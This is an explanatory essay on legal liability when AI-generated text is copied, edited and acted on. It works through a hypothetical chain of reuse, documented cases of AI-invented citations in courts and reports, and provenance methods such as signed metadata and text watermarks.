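# Who is responsible when AI-generated text is passed on, edited and acted on

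## The problem and the legal ideas needed to work on it

Liability for AI-generated text is the legal question of who must pay when that text leads to harm. The simplest case involves one company, one user and one bad answer. But people also copy, shorten and forward answers, or put them into documents that strangers follow, so the person harmed may be several steps removed from the person who asked the question.

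Suppose that Ana asks a general-purpose chatbot how strongly to dilute a cleaning concentrate for her patio. The chatbot gives a ratio that is too strong and adds "outdoors only". Ana pastes the answer into her neighbourhood group without saying where she got it. Ben copies it from there into a nursery's volunteer handbook but leaves out "outdoors only". Cara, who works at the nursery, follows the handbook in a closed room, and the mixture injures a child, Dee. Suppose too that neither the right ratio in that room nor the wrong ratio on a patio would have hurt anyone.

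These people and organisations are links in a chain of reuse, and what each of them knew will matter a good deal.

| Role | In the example | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that built the AI model | The maker of the model behind the chatbot | That models sometimes give wrong answers, but nothing about Ana |
| Deployer: the company that offers the model in a product | The company that runs the chatbot, perhaps the same one | Ana's question and the answer, if it kept them |
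| First user: the person whose prompt produced the text | Ana, who is also the first forwarder | That a chatbot wrote the text, and that it was for outdoor use |
| Forwarder: anyone who passes the text on. An editor is a forwarder who changes it | Ben, who is both | That the text had said "outdoors only", but not that an AI wrote it |
| The person who acts on the text | Cara | That the room was closed, but neither the warning nor the source |
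| Victim | Dee | Nothing |

The nursery is also a link in the chain, because it employs Cara and the handbook is its own. Nobody involved knew all the relevant facts. Ana knew about the chatbot but wasn't thinking of a closed room, and Cara, who was in one, had no reason to think a chatbot was involved.

### Why nobody can sue the chatbot

The bad ratio began with the chatbot, but the chatbot cannot be sued because an AI system is not a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in *AI and the Law* (2025) that somebody therefore has to find a human being or a company to answer for the system.

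Legislators could give some AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission points out that companies already have this status, as do temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Extending it to AI might fill gaps where no person is liable for what a system did. But developers could use the AI to shield themselves from liability, and the AI would need its own money before anyone could hold it to account. The need for money matters most to an injured child, who could not collect compensation from a defendant with no assets.

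The fullest English treatment of these questions is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. Six barristers wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs. The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (Fountain Court Chambers, 2026).

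The list of parties comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises it as suppliers of data, model developers, application developers, hosting companies, users and the third parties whom AI affects. Ana is a user and Dee is a third party. Ben does not fit easily into any of these categories, although his edit is half of what went wrong.

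Employers answer for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this rule vicarious liability. The taskforce rejects extending it to chatbots by treating them as the deployer's employees. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong, and an AI is not a person who can commit one. The rule still applies to the humans in the chain, so if Cara was careless, the nursery answers for her.

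Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, an obligation to protect someone that they keep even if they hand the work to somebody else. A hospital owes one to its patients, so an NHS trust cannot escape liability by blaming the company that built a faulty diagnostic tool. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final statements, the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the AI to be used. A nursery that has taken charge of small children looks like a good candidate for such a duty. But the hospital example does not settle the nursery's case, because the hospital chose its tool and the nursery only ended up with a paragraph in a handbook.

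In the United States, the trial lawyer Rick Wagner argues in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) that software which an organisation selects, configures and builds into its routine is part of that organisation's own conduct. The precedent is Colossus, a program that insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims. Insurers described it as advisory, but courts looked at how insurers actually used it. The argument is persuasive about the deployer, which chose and configured a chatbot, but less so about the nursery, which adopted some text but never a system.

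### What Dee would have to prove

Dee has no agreement with anyone in the chain, except perhaps with the nursery through Dee's parents, so the main route to compensation is negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by carelessness. The taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* also defends it as the main American basis of liability for general-purpose models, although scholarship has mostly preferred other rules. The claimant has to prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities, and the claim fails if any one of them is not proved.

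First, the defendant must have owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to be careful towards the victim or people like the victim. In the classic case of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, and the judges held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a drinker with whom it had no contract. Cara clearly owes a duty to the children at the nursery, but it is much less clear whether Ana owes one to a child she has never heard of.

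Ana's silence about the source may count against her. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that a person who simply passes something on as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. Ana did not present the ratio as AI output, so her neighbours could fairly have taken it for her own advice, or at least for something she had checked.

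The defendant must also have breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Breach depends on someone's conduct, so a chatbot's wrong answer does not by itself prove that anyone was careless. For false statements by chatbots, the taskforce suggests looking at the design, testing and deployment decisions that let the bad output through.

The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, although its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. The makers would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable. They might well win anyway, since people who took all reasonable precautions have not breached a duty.

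Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts soften that result by letting a claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaves in a way that clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance. A wrong dilution ratio would be a borderline case, because the error is dangerous but most people who use chatbots know that they make errors. Breach is easier to show against the people in the chain. A court would not need an expert witness to see what is wrong with deleting "outdoors only" from instructions for a chemical.

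The next issue is factual causation, usually decided by the "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had acted properly. Dee would not have been hurt if the ratio had been right, or if "outdoors only" had stayed in the handbook, provided that Cara would have obeyed it. An injury can have several factual causes, so the bad ratio is still a cause despite Ben's edit. The test is harder to apply to the developer, because the proper comparison is with a careful developer, whose model might have given Ana the same wrong number.

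A harm has many but-for causes, and here they include whoever invited Ben to the neighbourhood group. Courts therefore add a legal limit, the scope of liability, which American lawyers often call proximate cause and English lawyers call legal causation. This limit depends mainly on foreseeability and intervening acts. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind to people of that kind. An intervening act is something a later person does that may make it unfair to hold the earlier one responsible.

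A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would come about. The Law Commission describes English law in this way, and Wagner cites Colorado decisions to the same effect. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how it is described. The deployer could easily foresee that someone would be hurt by an over-strong cleaning mixture, but it would be hard to foresee that a child would be hurt indoors because a stranger deleted the warning. The Law Commission also raises the concern that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", in which case nearly every harm might count as foreseeable and foreseeability would do little to limit liability.

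Last, the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates. Dee's physical injury is the clearest kind. If the only harm had been the nursery's closure for a week and its lost fees, the claim would be harder, because courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty to protect people from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan argues for widening the duty where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would.

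If no claim succeeds, Dee and Dee's family bear the loss, which is an ordinary outcome in private law. The Law Commission stresses that many harms have no liable defendant, with or without AI, and that the question for reformers is whether a particular gap in liability is acceptable.

### Contract, defamation and defective products

Contractual obligations come from what the parties agreed, and someone who breaks a promise can be liable even if they were careful. The taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the risk between companies in the AI supply chain, and Ana has probably accepted the deployer's terms of use. With limited exceptions, though, a contract gives rights only to the people who made it. Ana and Ben promised each other nothing, and neither promised Dee anything.

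Defamation protects reputation, so the claimant does not need to have suffered a physical injury. The claim is that somebody communicated a damaging false statement about the claimant to other people. The defendant must have published the statement, which in the final UKJT text means having "participated in, or authorised" its publication, according to Mishcon de Reya. A dilution ratio is not about anyone, so Dee has no claim of this kind. A named cleaner could have one if the chatbot had falsely written that they once poisoned a child, and Ana had pasted that.

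Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), courts in the United States instead look for a defect in the product, so much depends on whether software counts as a product.

No single AI statute replaces these older rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025, as Vos (2026) recounted in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*. The EU is relying on its revised rules on defective products, while claims for carelessness are still governed by each member state's own law. American courts have only recently begun to hear the first suits about general-purpose models. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the common law often guide American judges, approved a project called *Civil Liability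 for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to set out principles that build on existing tort law.

### The order of work

A lawyer for Dee would have to trace the text before turning to duty, where textbooks start, because at the outset she has only a child, a closed room and a handbook. Unless she can follow the text from Cara back through Ben and the neighbourhood group to Ana's prompt, the nursery and its staff will be the only defendants she can name. She then has to establish whether the ratio came from the AI or from Ana, who might have misread the label on the bottle. If it was Ana's own mistake, the developer and the deployer drop out of the case.

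Once she knows the path and the origin, she can test causation by correcting one mistake at a time and asking whether Dee would still have been harmed. She then considers whether a later act, such as Ben's deletion or Cara's use of the closed room, relieves the people before them of liability. She can now address duty with some precision, because what each person should have expected depends on what they saw and whom they were writing for. If more than one defendant is still liable, she finally divides the loss between them.

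## Reconstructing the path from the harm back to the prompt

Dee's lawyer has to work backwards from the injury because she doesn't know which prompt led to it. Starting from the prompt would mean searching the records of millions of conversations for one about a patio, and a court is unlikely to order that for a single claim.

### From the injury back to the first message

The lawyer first establishes what the last person read and did. She needs the handbook page as it stood on the day of the accident, the bottle of concentrate, and Cara's account of how much she mixed and whether any window was open. She needs these quickly, because the nursery has good reason to correct the handbook afterwards, and overwriting the page may destroy the best proof that the warning was missing. She also writes to the nursery at once to ask it to preserve its documents. In US federal courts, a party that expects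 a lawsuit and carelessly loses electronic evidence can face sanctions.

Next she collects the versions, which may include a printed handbook, a copy on a shared drive, Ben's notes and the original message in the neighbourhood group. Many online editors keep a history of who changed which words and when. A withdrawn version matters as much as the current one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Senator Charles Grassley asked two federal judges in 2025 to put faulty orders they had withdrawn back on the public docket, so that people could see what the courts had done.

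Then she compares the versions. A difference between two copies shows roughly where somebody made a change, and a shared oddity suggests that one copy came from the other. An invented court case is a very good marker because two people are unlikely to make up the same one independently, though two people who put the same question to the same model might both receive it. A dilution ratio is a poor marker because many labels give the same few ratios, so the wording around the number will usually help her more.

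From the comparison, she knows which sender to look for. Messaging apps store the sender, the time and the members of a group, and email headers list the servers a message passed through. This metadata survives forwarding fairly well but is mostly lost when someone copies the text. Ben carried over only the words when he retyped or pasted the ratio into the handbook, so for that step the lawyer must rely on his memory, the version history and the match in wording.

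At each link she asks the same five questions. Some of the answers in the example are still open.

| Link | What came in? | What did they change? | What did they say about the source? | To whom did they send it? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The chatbot's ratio, with "outdoors only" | Nothing | Nothing | The neighbourhood group | Unknown. Did she look at the label? |
| Ben | Ana's message, with the warning | He deleted the warning | Nothing, and he did not know | Readers of the handbook | Unknown. Did he ask Ana, or anyone at the nursery? |
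| The nursery | Ben's text | Unknown. Did anyone edit the handbook? | It issued the text as its own | Cara and the other volunteers and staff | Unknown. Did anyone approve the handbook? |
| Cara | The handbook page | Nothing in the text, but she used it indoors | Nothing | Nobody. She acted on it | Unknown. Did she read the bottle? |

Answering the third question requires the exact words, because "I asked a chatbot and it said this" and "this is what you need" may have different legal consequences for Ana. A witness asked a year later will probably remember the more flattering version.

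An investigator should collect documents before asking for explanations, because people who have passed on bad text are embarrassed and sometimes frightened for their jobs. A dated email helps to keep their accounts honest. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which includes the case of a New York lawyer who blamed false citations on viruses and malware on his computer. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that has read many of the orders behind the database, describes a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern.

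### The prompt and the logs

If the trail reaches Ana, her chat history is the most useful document in the case. It should contain her prompt, the full answer and the date. The prompt shows what the company running the chatbot could have known. Ana asked about a patio, and nothing in her question pointed to children or closed rooms. The answer shows whether the ratio was already wrong in the chatbot's reply. The lawyer should ask for the whole conversation, since an earlier reply may contain a warning that Ana did not paste.

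A screenshot is weaker evidence than an export of the account, and an export is weaker than a matching copy from the company. Users can crop a screenshot, delete a conversation and, in many products, edit a prompt and have the system answer again.

Some products let a user create a shared link to a web page that displays a copy of the conversation. If Ana had posted such a link instead of the text, anyone in the group could have read the question, the answer and the warning, and would have known that a chatbot wrote the answer. The person who made the link can usually take the page down, so the lawyer should save it as soon as she finds it.

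Ana may not want to hand any of this over. In an American lawsuit, the parties must give each other relevant documents in discovery, and a subpoena can compel people outside the case to produce them too. English procedure requires disclosure between the parties and, more narrowly, allows orders against outsiders. English courts can also make a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1970s case, which requires someone innocently mixed up in a wrong to reveal who committed it. This could help identify an anonymous member of the neighbourhood group. In California, a claimant can sue unnamed "Does" alongside the known defendants and add their names later.

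Even if Ana's conversation was private, it would normally be open to discovery unless a privilege protected it, such as the one covering what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York held that conversations with chatbots are not privileged.

The deployer may have its own copy. Its logs can also show which version of the model answered, what hidden instructions the deployer had given it, and which web pages it consulted, none of which Ana saw. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, shows how much a company can sometimes recover. It concerns a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI said its systems had flagged chats in which a user later identified as the suspect described gun violence to ChatGPT, and that it had reviewed them and banned the account.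 It reportedly contacted the police after the attack. But those chats had already drawn attention as dangerous, whereas a question about a patio would not have been flagged.

How long an ordinary chat is kept depends on retention rules. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a deleted conversation within about thirty days. That year a federal magistrate judge hearing a copyright suit brought by *The New York Times* ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, and OpenAI later said that the obligation ended in September. A court can therefore order a company to keep chats, but only those that still exist, and Dee's lawyer may not hear of Ana for months.

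Another obstacle in the United States is the Stored Communications Act, which bars certain communication services from giving the contents of a user's messages to a private litigant. Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations is debatable. It is usually simpler to make Ana export her own history, and to ask the deployer only for what she cannot supply.

Sometimes there is no chatbot conversation to find. In autumn 2026 a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that traced the precedent to an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone searching the web may not think of it as prompting an AI. A lawyer reconstructing the path would need the browser history, and would have to know to ask for it.

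### Why running the prompt again proves little

If the logs are gone but Ana remembers her question, typing it in again may not reproduce the answer she got, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasts older voice assistants, which retrieve fixed answers, with generative tools, which compose new text for each prompt. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UKJT identified an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs as one of the three features that set AI apart legally.

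A model's output is unpredictable because of how it produces text. It writes in small pieces, calculating how probable every possible next piece is, and the software then picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. An early difference of one word can change the rest of the answer.

Suppose the model gives the dangerous ratio in 5% of its answers to Ana's question. If the lawyer makes 20 fresh attempts, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that every answer will be safe. She would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A run of safe answers is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot gave Ana a safe one. If the dangerous ratio does turn up, the lawyer has shown that the model can make this mistake, which is useful, but Ana may still have misread a label.

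All of this assumes she is testing the same system, which she probably is not. Companies replace their models every few months and change the hidden instructions more often. Ana's earlier messages, and any facts the product remembered about her, may also have shaped the answer. A careful repeat would use the same model version and the same preceding conversation, and report how often the error appeared. Even then, it would be better evidence about the quality of the model than about what happened to Ana.

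### A brief that passed through two law firms

Most of this is easier to follow in a real case, and *Lacey v. State Farm* (Central District of California, 2025) is unusually well documented because the court made the lawyers explain themselves in sworn statements. This account draws on those statements and the sanctions order. Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, and two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case. In April 2025 he asked both sides for a short brief on which documents State Farm could keep confidential.

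A senior partner at Ellis George was busy with another trial, so he used three AI tools to help him write an outline: CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and the AI research tool in Westlaw, a legal database. On 9 April he emailed the outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning AI. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. He did further research on Westlaw and checked the cases he found there, but did not check the ones from the outline. The K&L Gates partner read the draft for its argument and assumed someone would check the citations before filing.

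K&L Gates had blocked lawyers without special training from using tools like CoCounsel, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. They still received AI-generated text by email from a trusted colleague.

Ellis George filed the brief on 14 April. Wilner found some of the authorities persuasive and went to read them. One quotation was not in the decision cited for it, and he could not find another case at all. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon to ask about both. A second version arrived at roughly the same time, supposedly with only cosmetic changes, but somebody had added a string of garbled typing to the false quotation. Around six o'clock a third version replaced both items, and the associate's covering email said the lawyers had included them "inadvertently".

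Wilner became more suspicious after comparing the three versions. He ordered the lawyers to say under oath who was responsible and whether they had used AI, and he required one of the senior lawyers to check every citation personally. The lawyers made their admissions within three days and later sent him the outline. About nine of the 27 citations in the first brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The third version, which the lawyers had offered as a correction, still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

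Wilner refused to consider the briefs and denied Lacey's motion for documents. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 in total, about $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs. He did not penalise any lawyer individually, because he thought their apologies were sincere. Lacey did not have to pay any of the money.

The Ellis George partner wrote in his sworn evidence that he could not tell whether a research tool had returned false information or he had made mistakes in copying his notes. Even with the outline and everyone's cooperation, nobody established which of the three tools went wrong. That hardly mattered to Wilner, since the lawyers were responsible for the brief wherever its contents came from, but it would matter a great deal to Dee, who would need to know which company to sue.

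A sanctions order is also a limited guide to Dee's prospects. Wilner was disciplining lawyers for their conduct in the case, and his stated aim was to deter others. He did not have to decide whether anyone owed Lacey a duty of care, and the makers of the AI tools were not before him.

### Invented cases in the courts' own orders

Wilner wrote that he had nearly put the false material into a judicial order. Other judges have put false material into theirs. In many American trial courts the winning side drafts an order and the judge edits and signs it, so text written by a lawyer takes on the authority of the court.

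In a Georgia divorce case, a woman who had moved to Texas asked the trial court to reopen the decree, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he began the case. The court refused, in an order that cited two cases that do not exist. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order, since she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The wife pointed out the nonexistent cases on appeal, but the lawyer's reply ignored the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support her request that the wife pay the lawyer's fees.

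The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the false cases into the order, because an appeals court in Georgia corrects legal errors and does not decide disputed facts. Watkins could only speculate that AI had written the lawyer's brief. The matching pair of citations makes it fairly plain that the false cases passed from the lawyer to the judge, but it is an inference that the lawyer got them from a chatbot.

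The Georgia Supreme Court went further in the murder case of Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years and had asked for a new trial. Justice Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, recounts that a prosecutor opposed her request with a brief containing invented cases, and that the trial judge then denied it in an order the same prosecutor had largely written. When the justices asked about the false citations in March 2026, the prosecutor told them she had prepared an order that was later revised, Law & Crime reports. Journalists obtained both the prosecutor's 37-page draft and the judge's 33-page order.

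So somebody at the trial court edited the draft, and false citations still got through. The justices ordered the State to hand over its communications with the trial judge about the draft. Dee's lawyer has to trace senders and versions in the same way. Nine days after the hearing, the prosecutor submitted an affidavit. According to the opinion in *Payne v. State*, she acknowledged that she had used AI to draft the briefs and the proposed order, and that nobody had independently verified the citations it generated. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* adds that she identified 12 bad citations beyond the nine the court had listed.

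The court cancelled the order and sent the case back. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). In July 2026 a trial judge in Atlanta addressed this weak point by extending the certification of citations to proposed orders as well as briefs (Emadi, 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*).

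In two federal cases, the AI text came from the judge's own office. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities suit against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to point out errors, which Grassley (2025) listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion contained quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and cases for which it stated the opposite of the actual outcome. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorisation, and that his office had released the decision by human error. He withdrew it.

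The second order came from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who paused a state law against diversity programmes in schools on 20 July 2025. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. FedScoop quotes the judge as saying that his office puts every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking tools, but that this early draft reached the public docket without that review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in the two judges' orders together, including misquoted state law and references to people who had no part in the case.

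Both judges' offices had a checking procedure, but the text bypassed it. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* confirms that the litigants caught the errors. American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so the litigants could not have sued them for the cost.

Courts elsewhere have faced the same problem. Charlotin lists a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on nonexistent authorities. He also lists a pending Indian case in which a party alleges that a tribunal cited invented Supreme Court judgments.

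### A reading list and a government report

Court papers are unusual because an opponent is paid to read them critically. In two episodes from 2025, AI text passed through ordinary business contracts instead.

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The invented titles were listed under the names of real novelists, including Isabel Allende. The newspapers had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndicate that sells ready-made material to many papers. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and admitted he had not checked it.

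Readers noticed and posted about it online. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement, and promised not to charge subscribers for that edition. King Features, which had a policy against AI-written content, stopped working with the freelancer. Each company seems to have relied on the one before it. Readers couldn't see that because the pages appeared under the newspaper's name, much as Ben's paragraph appeared under the nursery's.

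The other episode concerns a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. It reviewed the computer system that penalises job-seekers who miss their obligations. The department published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to scholarly works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version appeared in October and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

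Deloitte's repayment followed from its contract with the department, which had paid for a report and received a faulty one. A job-seeker harmed by a decision based on the report would have had no such contract to rely on, and would have been in much the same position as Dee. In June 2026, a report on AI by another large consulting firm, KPMG, also turned out to contain material invented by AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*).

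### How many cases there are, and which ones come to light

Charlotin keeps the best running count of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. He began it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether invented citations were a real problem. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports 712 cases in late December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

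Charlotin has logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, but some of it may be due to delays in finding cases. Subtracting these 1,390 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held last December. Charlotin evidently keeps finding old decisions, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

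The count covers court decisions that discuss AI-invented material at some length. It includes warnings as well as penalties but leaves out filings that no court has commented on. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill AI broke down the American entries in October 2026 and found 885 by people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The median payment in the lawyers' cases was $3,000 where the database gives a sum. In Britain, Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

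It is often hard to trace a chain back to a company because the AI tool isn't identified. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the AI tool column records only that AI use was implied or that the tool was unidentified. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the same for most incidents worldwide up to December 2025. It also found the writing assistant Grammarly among the named tools, so a person may have introduced errors into a document while believing they were only correcting its grammar. Courts rarely need to know which tool was used, since whoever signed the filing is responsible for it.

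Where the record shows how the text was passed on, the sender usually didn't mention AI, and the recipient had some reason to trust the sender. In the documented chains, several people could have checked the text, and some of them believed that somebody else had. The person who finally checked was usually outside the chain and looked up one specific thing. Where anybody paid money, it was a professional or a firm that had put its name to the work.

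These features can't be assumed to hold for AI errors in general, because they also make an error more likely to be noticed. An invented case or book is easy to expose because anyone can search a catalogue and find that it isn't there. Professionals with a reputation and a duty to a court are easy to hold to account. Charlotin himself doubts that there are many cases, "all things considered", but nobody knows how many faulty filings went unchallenged, so the database can't be used to calculate a rate.

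Scientific papers give a rough idea of how many errors can go unnoticed. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that the papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Preprint moderators and journals' publication checks had caught only a fraction of them. Invented references are relatively easy to catch, because a computer can check each one against a list of what exists. A computer could not check a cleaning instruction in a nursery handbook that way, and no opposing lawyer read the handbook. Unless a volunteer happened to compare the instruction with the label on the bottle, the first sign of the error would be an injury.

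## Showing that the text came from an AI

Suppose Dee's lawyer has traced the handbook paragraph to Ana's message in the neighbourhood group. Ana says a chatbot gave her the ratio, but she has deleted the conversation and cannot remember which of two chatbots she used. Unless the lawyer can show that an AI wrote the answer, the companies will reply that Ana probably misread the label on the bottle. Ana's message, say 200 words long, is the best text to test because it is the earliest copy and only Ana could have changed it.

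A company can attach a signed record to a file that its AI makes, or add a statistical pattern, called a watermark, to the AI's choice of words. Both are provenance data, meaning information attached to or hidden in content that shows where it came from. A company can also search its AI's stored answers for a match to the text. Anyone can run a detector, a program that estimates whether a text is written in the style of an AI.

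| Method | What a positive result shows | Effect of copying | Effect of trimming | Effect of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A company signed this exact file | Survives in a copy of the whole file, but usually not in pasted words | Breaks the match | Breaks the match |
| Text watermark | One company's model probably processed the text | None | Weakens it | Weakens or erases it |
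| Log matching | The system gave somebody this answer, and when | None | Small if distinctive wording remains | Weakens it |
| Style detector | The text resembles known AI writing | None | Leaves less to judge | Can change the result |

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file's content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signing metadata is *Content Credentials*, from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It centres on a record called a manifest.

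When an AI product creates an image, its software writes a manifest that names the tool and may give the time. It then calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if the image changes. The software adds the hash to the manifest and signs the manifest with the company's secret key. To check the file later, a program recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the company's public certificate to confirm the signature. If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since the company signed it.

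Files often lose their manifests before they reach a reader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that converting, re-saving or taking a screenshot of a file can strip them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, in a description they had to open. The same year Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. In some of these cases, the platform may have received the data and ignored it.

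The origin of pasted text is harder to show because there is no file. When Ana pastes the chatbot's answer into a message, she copies only the characters, not anything attached to the page or document they came from. Earlier C2PA guidance suggested keeping the manifest for such formats in a separate online repository.

Newer versions of the standard offer a way around this. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, describes how it works. Unicode contains 256 "variation selectors", invisible characters that normally choose between forms of a symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can encode a whole manifest in these characters, one for each byte. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library's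 page on PyPI, the result can survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley object that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for these characters.

Invisible characters would not have helped the lawyer much. Ben would have lost them by retyping the paragraph. If he had pasted it and then deleted "outdoors only", the hash would no longer have matched, so she would have known that someone had changed the text but not who. In any case, Anthropic attaches Content Credentials only to files and adds no hidden characters to Claude's text.

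### Text watermarks

A watermark survives pasting because it is in the choice of words. When a model picks its next word at random, several candidates may work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead, and anyone with the key can later check whether a text's words fit the resulting pattern.

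The textbook scheme comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each word, the software uses the key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green words somewhat more probable. A person with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. The test uses four symbols:

- T is the number of words in the text. (Real systems count tokens, the pieces in which models write, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words.)
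- γ, the Greek letter gamma, is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and so the share of green words to expect in unmarked text.
- G is the number of green words actually in the text.
- z measures how far G lies above the expected number, in units of ordinary chance variation (standard deviations).

The formula is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text should contain about 100 green words, and the bottom of the fraction is √50, or about 7.07. If Ana's message contains 130 green words, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance.

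If someone replaces half the words, the 100 remaining words still include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance. The expected G is therefore 115, and z falls to about 2.1, a score that nearly 2% of unmarked texts would reach by chance.

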